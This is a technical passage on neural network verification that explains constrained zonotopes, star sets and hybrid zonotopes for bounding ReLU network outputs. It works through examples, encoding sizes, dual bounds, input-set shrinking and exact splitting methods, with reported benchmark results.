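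Slack factors turn this into the equation form. On the parallelogram, h is at most u and h − z is at most −l, so two slack factors ζ and ζ′ give

h = (u/2)(1 + ζ) and h − z = (−l/2)(1 + ζ′).

This encoding adds three generators and two equations per unstable neuron. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) also uses one slack factor per half-space, but uses it to cut out each linear piece of the exact set.

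Zhang and Xu use four new factors, here τ₁ to τ₄, and three equations. They delete the old entries in the neuron's row and set h = uτ₁, so only the equations connect h to z:

- **τ₁ + τ₂ = 1.** Since τ₂ is at most 1, τ₁ is at least 0, and therefore h ≥ 0.
- **−Gᵢξ + uτ₁ + (u − l)τ₃ = cᵢ + u − l.** Because z = cᵢ + Gᵢξ, this means h − z = (u − l)(1 − τ₃). The right side is never negative, so h ≥ z.
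- **−Gᵢξ + (u − l)τ₁ + (u − l)τ₄ = cᵢ − u.** Since τ₄ is at least −1, (u − l)τ₁ is at most z − l. Multiplying by u/(u − l) gives the upper line, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ranges of τ₂, τ₃ and τ₄ are wide enough to exclude no other points, so the result is the same triangle. In the text, Zhang and Xu give one of the three half-spaces as x ≥ 0, where x is the neuron's input and y is its output. They must mean y ≥ 0, which is the condition in their matrix, because x ≥ 0 would remove every negative input and make the method unsound.

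For the digit network with 784 inputs and 100 unstable neurons in each of its six hidden layers, the encodings have these sizes:

| Encoding | Added per unstable neuron | Total at the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1 generator, 2 inequalities | 1,384 generators, 1,200 inequalities |
| PyRAT's constraints with slack factors | 3 generators, 2 equations | 2,584 generators, 1,200 equations |
| Zhang and Xu | 4 generators, 3 equations | 3,184 generators, 1,800 equations |

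The slack factors add little work in linear layers. Their generators are zero and stay zero after multiplication by any weight matrix, so a program can skip them. Each encoding has at most 1,384 nonzero generators, as many as the plain zonotope. The additional computation comes when the verifier calculates bounds, because the constraints prevent it from setting each factor to −1 or 1 independently.

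The encodings also differ in their parent zonotopes. Dropping the constraints from PyRAT's set leaves the zonotope that DeepZ would compute, while dropping the equations from the set that Zhang and Xu use leaves only the bound that h lies in [−u, u]. For the running network, PyRAT's parent zonotope gives s the range [−0.5, 3.5], and the other gives it [−3.5, 4.5]. PyRAT's encoding is therefore better for a tool that computes quick bounds before it uses the constraints.

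### The running network with constraints

For both neurons in the first ReLU layer, l = −2, u = 2 and λ = μ = 0.5. The formulas for h₁ and h₂ stay as they were, and multiplying the new inequalities by 2 gives:

- ξ₁ + ξ₂ + η₁ ≥ −1, from h₁ ≥ 0
- −ξ₁ − ξ₂ + η₁ ≥ −1, from h₁ ≥ z₁
- ξ₁ − ξ₂ + η₂ ≥ −1, from h₂ ≥ 0
- −ξ₁ + ξ₂ + η₂ ≥ −1, from h₂ ≥ z₂

Together, the inequalities for the first neuron imply η₁ ≥ |z₁| − 1. The right side is the value of η₁ that reproduces the true output, so η₁ can now be too large but not too small. The same holds for η₂.

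The set of possible h shrinks from an octagon to a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2). The pentagon has an area of 3.5, half the octagon's 7.

The next linear step again gives s = 1.5 + ξ₁ + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂. Adding the inequalities for h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 cancels ξ₂ and leaves

2ξ₁ + η₁ + η₂ ≥ −2.

Half of the left side is s − 1.5, so s ≥ 0.5. The upper bound is still 3.5, so s lies in [0.5, 3.5]. The last ReLU is now stable, so g equals s and the analysis needs no further factor or constraint. With the plain zonotope, the analysis treated this neuron as unstable and gave the range [−0.4375, 3.5] for g.

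Keeping a box alongside the zonotope gave the same range for s. In fact, the pentagon is the part of the octagon inside the box [0, 2]². But a box can encode only h ≥ 0, not h ≥ z, which relates the output to the factors of the input. This matters if the layer has a third neuron with input z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2. Its range is [0, 4], so it is stable and h₃ = z₁ + 2. The exact range of h₁ − h₃ is [−2, 0]. The zonotope gives [−3, 0] and the box gives [−4, 2], so intersecting these ranges still gives [−3, 0]. Adding the constraint h₁ ≥ z₁ to the zonotope gives the exact range.

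### Why the upper bound does not improve

The true maximum of s is 2.5, but its maximum over the constrained zonotope is still 3.5. As in the parallelogram relaxation, the upper lines allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at z₁ = z₂ = 1, and this point satisfies all four inequalities.

Any convex relaxation of a single neuron must allow 1.5. For the first neuron, the point (1, 1.5) lies on the upper edge of the triangle, one quarter of the way from (2, 2) to (−2, 0). Both endpoints are on the neuron's graph, so any convex enclosure of the graph also contains the points between them. But in the diamond, z₁ reaches 2 and −2 only where z₂ is 0, so averaging those two points gives z₂ = 0, not z₂ = 1. The triangle relaxation misses this because it describes each neuron separately.

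Another inequality on z₁ and h₁ alone would not tighten the bound, because the triangle in those two variables is already the smallest convex enclosure. Adding h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which involves both neurons, would reduce the pentagon to the exact triangle and give the true range of s. Froese and colleagues list multi-neuron verification among the practical approaches. Splitting the set at an unstable neuron is another way to remove the overestimate.

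The two-neuron example from AI2 shows the same limitation. The triangle relaxation still allows h₁ − h₂ to reach 0.5, as DeepZ's parallelogram does, because the output at that point lies on the upper line, which the added constraints do not change.

### Star sets

Many verifiers use star sets instead of constrained zonotopes. The documentation of LazySets, a library for set computations, on JuliaHub traces them to earlier work on verification by simulation. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied them to ReLU networks. A star set contains all points

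c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

for which the variables α satisfy a condition called the predicate. The vectors vⱼ play the role of generators. In the general definition that *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives, the predicate can be any set of values for α, so a star set need not be convex or bounded. Tran and colleagues use only linear inequalities, Cα ≤ d.

The variables of a star set need not lie between −1 and 1. For example, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes a pixel whose value before the ReLU is x = −1 + α. A new variable β represents the output, with the constraints

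β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α.

The last line passes through (x, β) = (−3, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle therefore covers the input range [−3, 1], so α must run from −2 to 2. A constrained zonotope would halve this factor and double its generator.

Tran and colleagues likewise add one variable and three inequalities per unstable neuron. PyRAT needs only two inequalities because the cube already gives the upper line. Cutting a star set with a half-space adds one inequality and no variable, as it does in PyRAT's form. The equation form also needs a slack factor.

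Every constrained zonotope is a star set whose predicate includes −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1 for each factor. Conversely, a star set with a bounded linear predicate is a bounded convex polytope, so by the theorem of Scott and colleagues it is also a constrained zonotope. The two representations can therefore express the same sets in the ReLU methods described here. In practice, they differ because a constrained zonotope's factors already lie in a cube, so its parent zonotope gives immediate, though looser, bounds. For a general star set, one must first derive limits on the variables from the predicate.

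NNV, the tool in which Tran and colleagues implemented their method, offers several levels of precision. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes an exact version, an approximate version and a relaxed version with a parameter that controls how much further the set may grow. Setting the parameter to zero gives the approximate version, and larger values make the analysis faster but less precise.

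## How are bounds and proofs obtained from a constrained zonotope?

A plain zonotope gives the bounds of a neuron through a row sum, because each factor can take its own worst value. Constraints rule this out. In the running network, the row sum for

s = 1.5 + ξ₁ + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂

sets all three factors to −1 and returns −0.5. But these values give h₁ + h₂ = −1, which contradicts the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. The verifier has to choose the factor values together, which is a linear program.

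### Two linear programs per neuron

A neuron's input is z = c + r₁ξ₁ + … + rₚξₚ, where r is the neuron's row of the generator matrix. The lower and upper bounds on z are its smallest and largest values over all factor values that lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy Aξ + b ≥ 0. Computing each bound takes one linear program. For s, the bounds are 0.5 and 3.5.

The verifier needs these bounds in every ReLU layer, not only at the output, because l and u determine the triangle of each unstable neuron. The number of linear programs therefore grows with the number of neurons. The digit network from the earlier example has six hidden layers of 500 neurons. Suppose again that 100 neurons in each layer are unstable. The first hidden layer needs no linear programs because the input box has no constraints. The other five layers have 2,500 neurons and need 5,000 programs, two per neuron.

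The programs also grow with depth. In PyRAT's encoding, they have 884 factors and 200 inequalities in the second hidden layer, and 1,284 factors and 1,000 inequalities in the sixth. Proving that one class scores higher than the nine others requires nine more programs, each with 1,384 factors and 1,200 inequalities. Most of these inequalities involve every input factor, so the last constraint matrix has about 1.2 million nonzero entries. At one second per program, a single image would take about 83 minutes.

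In the worst case, all 3,000 hidden neurons are unstable, and the encoding of Zhang and Xu adds 12,000 factors and 9,000 equations.

### One linear program for an emptiness check

A safety proof must show that the output set and the unsafe set do not intersect. If both are constrained zonotopes, their intersection is also a constrained zonotope, and the verifier only has to check whether it is empty.

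Zhang and Xu use a test from Scott and colleagues to check whether a constrained zonotope is empty. The test minimizes the largest absolute value, t, of factors that satisfy all the equations, and is solved without the usual limits of ±1. The set is empty exactly when the minimum t is above 1 or the equations have no solution. The test is a linear program because the condition on t can be written as the inequalities −t ≤ ξⱼ ≤ t.

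Suppose that values of s between −1 and 0 are unsafe in the running network. The unsafe set is then s = −0.5 + 0.5γ with a factor γ. In the encoding with slack factors, h₁ = 1 + ζ₁ and h₂ = 1 + ζ₂, so s = 2.5 + ζ₁ + ζ₂. A common point requires

ζ₁ + ζ₂ = −3 + 0.5γ.

If no factor is larger than t in absolute value, the left side is at least −2t and the right side is at most −3 + 0.5t. Both bounds can hold only if t ≥ 1.2. Since 1.2 is above 1, the sets do not intersect and s never takes an unsafe value.

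This test checks all the conditions that define the unsafe set at once, unlike the quick test for plain zonotopes. If the output set is an over-approximation, an intersection with the unsafe set is still inconclusive.

Zhang and Xu need N × T of these programs to check a network-controlled system against N unsafe sets over T time steps. Their exact method needs one for every piece of the reachable set at every step. By their count, which treats each equation as two inequalities, checking the digit network's ten outputs against an unsafe box would involve 3,194 factors and 10,008 inequalities. The verifier solves this large program only once, whereas bounding the hidden neurons requires solving thousands of programs.

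### Solving fewer programs

If the row sums of the parent zonotope show that a neuron is stable, it remains stable under the constraints. The verifier can therefore compute row sums for all neurons and solve linear programs only for those that still look unstable. In the digit network, if 100 neurons in each of five layers looked unstable, the verifier would solve 1,000 programs, two per neuron, instead of 5,000. Some neurons need only one program, because a lower bound of zero or more proves that the neuron is stable.

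Star-set tools use the same shortcut. The *NNV* tool paper (2020) describes estimating the ranges of all neurons from the ranges of the predicate variables alone, without the constraints that connect those variables. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, a parameter in NNV's relaxed version sets how many bounds come from linear programs and how many from looser estimates.

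A verifier can even ignore the constraints when computing bounds for all hidden layers and use them only to check the final property. In the running network, the row sum then puts s in [−0.5, 3.5], so the verifier treats the last ReLU as unstable and adds a factor, along with the constraints g ≥ 0 and g ≥ s. The final linear program still gives g ≥ 0.5, because the earlier constraints imply s ≥ 0.5. The upper bound remains 3.5.

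The relaxation loses precision in the relation between g and s. The true g always equals s, but the triangle's upper constraint, g ≤ 0.875(s + 0.5), allows g = 0.875 at s = 0.5. If a later layer computed g − s, the result could be as high as 0.375 instead of 0.

### Removing constraints

Removing constraints makes each program smaller. In the inequality form, the verifier can delete any row of A and b. This may enlarge the set, but the set still contains all its original points, so the analysis remains sound.

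In the equation form, the verifier can solve an equation for one factor and substitute the result everywhere else. This removes one equation and one factor. The set grows only because the substitution drops the condition that the removed factor lies between −1 and 1.

The choice of factor matters, as the running network's exact output triangle shows. The triangle is given by h₁ = 1 + ξ₁ and h₂ = 1 + ξ₂, subject to ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ = −1.

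- **Removing ζ** leaves h₁ = 1 + ξ₁ and h₂ = 1 + ξ₂ with no constraint. This is the square [0, 2]², which gives [0.5, 4.5] for s.
- **Removing ξ₂** leaves h₁ = 1 + ξ₁ and h₂ = ζ − ξ₁. This is a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, −2), which gives [0.5, 2.5] for s.

Both sets have area 4, twice that of the triangle, but only the second preserves the exact range of s. As with generator reduction, the better choice depends on the next layer. Zhang and Xu recommend reducing their sets in deep networks but do not test how much precision this loses.

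### PyRAT's dual bound

According to Lemesle and colleagues, standard solvers scale poorly with network size and the number of constraints, and are often unsound because of rounding. PyRAT therefore avoids them and computes bounds from the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier θₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint.

Take any factor values that satisfy the constraints. Every expression Aₖξ + bₖ is then at least zero, where Aₖ is row k of A, and so is any sum of these expressions with nonnegative multipliers. Subtracting such a sum from z cannot increase it:

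z ≥ z − Σₖ θₖ(Aₖξ + bₖ).

The right side is an affine function of the factors. Its constant is c − Σₖθₖbₖ, and the coefficient of ξⱼ is rⱼ − ΣₖθₖAₖⱼ. Its minimum over the whole cube is a row sum, and the minimum over the smaller set that satisfies the constraints cannot be lower. Therefore

z ≥ c − Σₖ θₖbₖ − Σⱼ |rⱼ − Σₖ θₖAₖⱼ|.

Any choice of nonnegative multipliers gives a valid lower bound. If all multipliers are zero, the formula is the ordinary row sum of the parent zonotope. The best multipliers give exactly the value of the linear program if the constrained zonotope is not empty. Applying the formula to −z gives upper bounds.

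For the lower bound of s, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the multipliers of h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. Then s − θ₁h₁ − θ₂h₂ has these coefficients:

- constant: 1.5 − 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂
- ξ₁: 1 − 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂
- ξ₂: 0.5θ₂ − 0.5θ₁
- η₁: 0.5 − 0.5θ₁
- η₂: 0.5 − 0.5θ₂

The bound is the constant minus the absolute values of the other four:

| Multipliers (θ₁, θ₂) | Constant | Sum of absolute values | Lower bound on s |
|---|---|---|---|
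| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 2) | −0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

The multipliers (1, 1) cancel all the factors and give the exact minimum. All five bounds are valid, but using only one of the two constraints does not improve the bound here, and multipliers that are too large make it worse than the row sum.

PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, using standard optimisers such as Adam. At each step, the factor values that minimise the affine function determine how to change each multiplier. If these values violate a constraint, a small enough increase in its multiplier raises the bound, and if they satisfy it strictly, a small enough decrease raises the bound. PyRAT sets any multiplier that would become negative to zero.

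For s, the search starts at (0, 0), where the minimising values are −1 for ξ₁, η₁ and η₂. ξ₂ has coefficient zero, so it can take any value. Setting it to 0 makes h₁ and h₂ both −0.5, so both constraints fail by 0.5. With a step size of 1, the search moves to (0.5, 0.5) and then, by the same calculation, to (1, 1). The verifier could stop at (0.5, 0.5), because a lower bound of 0 proves that the last ReLU is active.

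A search of the dual can stop early and still return a valid lower bound on z, though the bound may be loose. Stopping early in the original program is unsafe because any factor values that satisfy the constraints give a value of z at or above the minimum, so the returned "lower bound" can be too high. Rounding errors during the dual search also leave the bound valid, as long as the final evaluation of the formula rounds in the safe direction. PyRAT can guarantee this rounding on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor (GPU), where its calculations are faster.

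Evaluating the formula once for the digit network's output requires multiplying the vector of multipliers by a 1,200 × 1,384 matrix. This takes about 1.66 million multiplications, about as many as running the network on one image, and computing the gradient takes about as many again. A hundred-step search for one bound therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on a few hundred images.

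The same idea can prove that a set is empty. If s ≤ 0 is unsafe, we add −s ≥ 0 to the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. With all three multipliers equal to 1, the sum is −s + h₁ + h₂ = −0.5. Any factor values that satisfied all three constraints would make this sum at least zero, so no such values exist.

### Zonotopes in a dual method

Multipliers can also separate a network into layers. ZonoDual, a method introduced by Jordan and colleagues in 2022, does this by building on an earlier technique called Lagrangian decomposition, which makes two copies of the inputs to each ReLU layer. One copy is the result of the previous layer, and the other enters the ReLU. The method drops the requirement that the copies be equal and adds their difference, weighted by multipliers ρ, to the quantity it bounds. The layers then share no variables, so the method can solve a separate small problem for each one.

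For actual inputs the two copies are equal and the added terms cancel, so every choice of ρ gives a valid bound. The multipliers can be negative here because the constraints are equations, not inequalities.

In the running network, let z be the copy that comes from the inputs and z′ the copy that enters the first ReLU layer. For any ρ, s is at most the sum of

- the maximum of ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ over the inputs,
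- the maximum of ReLU(z₁′) + ReLU(z₂′) − ρ₁z₁′ − ρ₂z₂′ over a set that contains all possible z′, and
- the bias 0.5.

Earlier methods used a box for z′. With the box [−2, 2]² and ρ = (0, 0), the three parts are 0, 4 and 0.5, which add up to the interval bound of 4.5. With ρ = (0.5, 0.5), they are 1, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5. This is the best bound any ρ gives, and also the best the triangle relaxation can give. Jordan and colleagues note that BDD+, a decomposition method with boxes, can never give a tighter bound than a linear program built from triangles.

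ZonoDual uses a zonotope for z′, here the diamond. With ρ = (0, 0), the second part falls from 4 to 2, which gives the true maximum of 2.5.

Since this maximum is easy to compute in two dimensions but not in many, ZonoDual splits the neurons of a larger layer into pairs and computes the maximum for each pair separately. The sum of these maxima is at least the joint maximum, so the result is still sound. Treating each neuron alone would give the box again, and larger groups would give tighter bounds but take longer. ZonoDual pairs neurons whose joint zonotope looks least like a box.

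The method starts with DeepZ's zonotopes and improves ρ by gradient ascent, typically for 1,000 steps. It then merges the pairs in the last layer into groups of up to 20 neurons and bounds each group with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver can stop early and still provide a valid bound. Jordan and colleagues found that this last step improved the bounds substantially even though it changed only one layer.

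They tested bounds on networks with up to 6,244 ReLUs and report that ZonoDual was both tighter and faster than the linear program with triangles. They also counted how many digit images each method could prove robust:

| Network | ε | BDD+, with boxes | ZonoDual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19.8% in 7 s | 28.5% in 24 s |
| 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19.1% in 15 s | 21.8% in 19 s |
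| 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 33.2% in 8 s | 41.8% in 28 s |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 27.4% in 17 s | 29.7% in 26 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 16.6% in 6 s | 52.6% in 38 s |

Zonotopes helped most on the convolutional network and only a little on the two deepest networks. β-CROWN, which also splits undecided problems into smaller ones, proved between 62% and 77% on the same networks. It was also faster on the convolutional network, taking 7 seconds. ZonoDual could be combined with splitting, but Jordan and colleagues doubt that it would overtake β-CROWN, which has to bound millions of subproblems and does so very quickly. The mixed-integer programs are another obstacle because they do not benefit from GPUs.

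### Using the safety property to shrink the input set

Koller and colleagues use constraints to describe the unsafe outputs rather than the shape of the ReLU, and use these constraints to discard inputs already proved safe.

This works because the input and output zonotopes share factors. The output is y = c + Gξ + Hη, where ξ contains the input's factors and η the factors that the ReLU approximations added. Suppose that outputs with aᵀy ≥ β are unsafe. The error terms can contribute at most Σⱼ|aᵀHⱼ|, where Hⱼ is a column of H. An input can therefore be unsafe only if

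aᵀGξ ≥ β − aᵀc − Σⱼ|aᵀHⱼ|.

This inequality involves only the input's factors. The verifier keeps the inputs that satisfy it and runs the analysis again on the smaller set. Fewer neurons are now unstable, or their ranges are narrower, so the second enclosure is usually tighter.

In the running network, this proves g ≤ 3, which neither the parallelogram nor the triangle could prove in one pass. Since g = ReLU(s), an unsafe output requires s ≥ 3. The terms 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ contribute at most 1, so s ≥ 3 requires

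1.5 + ξ₁ + 1 ≥ 3, or ξ₁ ≥ 0.5.

Since ξ₁ = x₁, every input with x₁ < 0.5 is safe. The second pass starts from the box with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both z₁ and z₂ now have the range [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], so λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. With a new factor ξ₁′ for the shorter interval, x₁ = 0.75 + 0.25ξ₁′, and the zonotope gives

s = 2.1 + 0.4ξ₁′ + 0.2η₁ + 0.2η₂.

This is at most 2.9, so the remaining inputs are safe too. The proof uses plain zonotopes and does not split the input set. Proving a tighter limit takes more passes. For example, proving g < 2.6 takes five. The first four raise the lower limit on x₁ from −1 to 0.1, 0.62, 0.87 and 0.99, and the fifth leaves no inputs.

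The shrunken set contains all unsafe inputs, but its image no longer contains all reachable outputs. The method can therefore prove or disprove a property, but it does not compute a reachable set.

### Bounding the factors without linear programs

If the new inequalities involve several factors, the remaining inputs form a constrained zonotope. Finding its exact bounding box would again take two linear programs per dimension, which would limit the use of GPUs. Koller and colleagues therefore bound each factor using one inequality at a time, setting the other factors to the limits that allow it the widest range.

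In Koller and colleagues' two-input example, the unsafe outputs give the inequality ξ₁ − ξ₂ ≥ 1. Since ξ₂ is at least −1, ξ₁ must be at least 0, and since ξ₁ is at most 1, ξ₂ must be at most 0. The remaining factor values therefore lie in the box [0, 1] × [−1, 0], which has area 1. The exact set is a triangle of area 0.5, so the box includes some factor values that the inequality excludes. This is the smallest box that contains the exact set, but with several inequalities the calculation can give a larger box than necessary. The verifier can repeat the calculation with the new limits, which may narrow them further, and Koller and colleagues do so at most four times.

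They compared this shortcut with exact linear programs on 45 problems for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Both versions proved all 45, but the linear programs took 823.3 seconds on average and the shortcut took 1.0 second. The verifier split each problem into almost as many subproblems with the exact bounds (277.0 on average) as with the shortcut (277.6). The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so the comparison does not show how loose the shortcut's bounds become for images.

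A second experiment measured the effect of shrinking the input set. In each cell, the first number is without this step and the second is with it:

| Problems | Solved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 99.5% / 99.5% | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 s / 0.8 s |
| Sentence classification | 80.8% / 89.2% | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 s / 0.3 s |
| Condition-based maintenance | 100% / 100% | 3.5 / 1.5 | 8.6 s / 0.1 s |
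| Image classification (cora) | 40.0% / 81.1% | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 s / 0.1 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 100% / 100% | 118 / 111 | 18.7 s / 36.1 s |

The averages include only problems that both versions solved. Shrinking the input set reduced the number of subproblems everywhere, but it adds computation to each step. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so splitting the input set already works well. The extra computation nearly doubled the running time on these networks.

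Most of the additional problems were solved by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. On cora, counterexamples rose from 54 to 128, while proofs stayed at 18. For sentence classification, the method added 77 counterexamples and 13 proofs. A likely reason is that the verifier tests candidate inputs from the current set, and it is more likely to find an unsafe input when that set is smaller but still contains all of them.

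*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) applies similar ideas in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2025, an international competition for neural network verifiers. The method uses linear constraints to remove inputs that are already verified or irrelevant to a subproblem, and to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. These constraints often come from linear bounds the verifier already computes, and the method processes them on a GPU without an external solver.

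## Can splitting or binary factors give the exact output set?

A verifier can compute the exact output set of any ReLU network by splitting the incoming set at zero for every unstable neuron and keeping both parts. The number of parts can grow exponentially. A hybrid zonotope stores all of them in one object of moderate size, but computing bounds from it is then hard. Branch and bound makes only the splits that a particular proof requires.

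### Cutting at zero and keeping both parts

Zhang and Xu adapt an exact algorithm that Tran and colleagues wrote for star sets. It works on a list of constrained zonotopes, which at first contains only the input set. For each layer and each set in the list, it proceeds as follows:

1. Apply the affine map and compute the range of every neuron.
2. Leave active neurons unchanged and set the coordinates of inactive neurons to zero.
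3. For an unstable neuron i, cut the set at zᵢ = 0. Keep the part with zᵢ ≥ 0 as it is, and set coordinate i to zero in the part with zᵢ ≤ 0.
4. Treat the next unstable neuron in the same way, in both parts.

AI2 makes the same cuts but encloses each part in a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes represent the parts exactly, so their union is the exact output set. However, each cut can double the number of sets and adds a slack factor and an equation to each set.

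Zhang and Xu tested the algorithm on a simple model of position and velocity with a three-layer network as its controller. Computing the exact sets for five time steps took 1.214 seconds. Their triangle method, which keeps a single set, took 0.320 seconds, and its last set exceeded the exact one by 0.8 in their measure of relative size.

### The four pieces in the running network

In the running network, the algorithm cuts the diamond z₁ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ and z₂ = ξ₁ − ξ₂ twice, with a slack factor ζ₁ for the first neuron and ζ₂ for the second. This gives four constrained zonotopes:

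| Neurons 1 and 2 | Equations | Output h | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, active | ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ₁ = 1, ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ζ₂ = 1 | (ξ₁ + ξ₂, ξ₁ − ξ₂) | triangle |
| active, inactive | ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ₁ = 1, ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ζ₂ = −1 | (ξ₁ + ξ₂, 0) | segment |
| inactive, active | ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ₁ = −1, ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ζ₂ = 1 | (0, ξ₁ − ξ₂) | segment |
| inactive, inactive | ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ₁ = −1, ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ζ₂ = −1 | (0, 0) | point |

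In the first piece, h₁ + h₂ = 2ξ₁, which is at most 2 because ξ₁ ≤ 1. The triangle relaxation does not imply this inequality. The last ReLU is active in every piece, and together the pieces give the exact range [0.5, 2.5] for g.

### A formula for every sign pattern

Chung and colleagues write out all the pieces of a layer at once. For a layer with n neurons, their formula gives one constrained zonotope for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Let cᵢ be the centre of neuron i and rᵢ the sum of the absolute values in its generator row. The equation for the neuron is

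- zᵢ = dᵢ(1 + ζᵢ) with dᵢ = (rᵢ + cᵢ)/2, if the pattern makes it active, or
- zᵢ = −dᵢ(1 + ζᵢ) with dᵢ = (rᵢ − cᵢ)/2, if the pattern makes it inactive.

The formula is exact only for unstable neurons. If zᵢ lies in [1, 3], so cᵢ = 2 and rᵢ = 1, the inactive pattern should give an empty set. But dᵢ is −0.5, and the equation allows zᵢ to lie in [0, 1]. This interval touches [1, 3] at 1, so the formula adds the false output 0. The usual emptiness test does not remove it, because the factors reach exactly 1 and the test rejects only sets that need a larger value. The result is still sound, but a program should apply the formula only to unstable neurons.

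Chung and colleagues used the formula to train a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons, two outputs and about 50 parameters. The network had to approximate a given function while its output set avoided an unsafe square. The trained network satisfied the constraint, though its mean squared error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127. A thousand training steps took about five hours, compared with half a second without the constraint.

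Much of this work was avoidable because, with only two inputs, at most 56 of the 1,024 constrained zonotopes for ten neurons correspond to a region of inputs. A program that splits the set one neuron at a time and immediately drops empty parts doesn't have to build most of the 1,024 sets. Chung and colleagues suggest removing empty sets after each layer, and note that their program used only 1–5% of the GPU's capacity.

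### Binary factors

Bird, Pangborn and colleagues introduced hybrid zonotopes in 2021 to analyse systems that combine continuous motion with logical switches. A hybrid zonotope contains all points

c + Gξ + Hβ, with Aξ + Bβ = b,

where the factors ξ lie between −1 and 1 as before, and each factor in β is either −1 or 1. Fixing β leaves a constrained zonotope. With q binary factors, the set is therefore a union of up to 2^q constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty.

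Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, write the graph of a single ReLU in this form. For a neuron with the range [−2, 2], as in the running network, their formula is

z = α₁ + α₂ and h = 1 + α₁,

with two more continuous factors γ₁ and γ₂, one binary factor β, and the equations

α₁ + α₂ = γ₁ + γ₂ + 2β and 1 + α₁ = γ₁ + β.

If β = 1, the second equation gives γ₁ = α₁. The first becomes α₂ = γ₂ + 2, which is possible only for α₂ = 1 and γ₂ = −1, so z and h both equal 1 + α₁. This gives the active half of the graph. If β = −1, the second equation becomes γ₁ = α₁ + 2, so α₁ = −1. Then h = 0 and z = α₂ − 1 ranges from −2 to 0, which gives the inactive half.

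A third equation connects z to the output of the previous layer. For the first neuron of the running network, this equation is α₁ + α₂ = ξ₁ + ξ₂. Each neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox, builds this set automatically.

Stable neurons need no binary factor, so *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* counts only the unstable ones. For the digit network with 784 inputs and 600 unstable neurons, this gives 3,184 continuous factors, 600 binary factors and 1,800 equations. Zhang and Xu's triangle encoding has the same numbers of continuous factors and equations. The exact set therefore takes little more space to store than this relaxation, even though it can represent a union of up to 2⁶⁰⁰ constrained zonotopes.

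Ortiz and colleagues describe the graph of the whole network, which pairs every input with its output. A verifier can build this set once for a large input region and later intersect it with any smaller input set. For a network with n inputs, each intersection adds n equations besides those of the input set. This saves work when a verifier checks the same network for many images.

Intersecting the graph with a set of outputs also gives all the inputs that lead to them. In the running network, the inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both give g = 2, but the input (0.5, 0) halfway between them gives g = 1.5. The set of inputs with g ≥ 2 is therefore not convex, so no single constrained zonotope can represent it, but a hybrid zonotope can.

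### The price of a bound

To find the largest value of s, the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer program over the continuous and binary factors. A solver usually starts by letting each binary factor take any value between −1 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which gives a valid but possibly loose bound. If the bound is too loose, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with one binary factor fixed at −1 in the first and at 1 in the second. In the worst case it has to examine exponentially many combinations of binary values. Hybrid zonotopes thus avoid the need for exponential storage, but computing with them can still take exponential time.

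Computing exact ranges for the n neurons of a layer would require solving 2n mixed-integer programs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* instead uses ranges from CROWN, a fast method that computes linear bounds. The set remains exact even if these ranges are too wide, because the connecting equation allows only values of z that occur. However, wider ranges make the solver's first bound looser. For example, at z = 0, the relaxed graph allows h up to 1 for the range [−2, 2] but up to 5 for the range [−10, 10].

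Relaxing β in the formula of Ortiz and colleagues turns the graph of each ReLU into its triangle. The solver's first upper bound on s in the running network is therefore 3.5, the same bound an ordinary constrained zonotope gives.

An earlier construction has a tighter relaxation but can be far larger. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) cut the set at each unstable neuron and join the two parts with a new binary factor. Both parts keep all the existing binary factors, so each unstable neuron doubles the number of factors and adds one. Twenty unstable neurons can produce 1,048,575 binary factors, where the later construction needs 20. However, relaxing the factor that joins two constrained zonotopes gives their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both. For the running network, this is the exact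 triangle, and the first bound on s is already 2.5.

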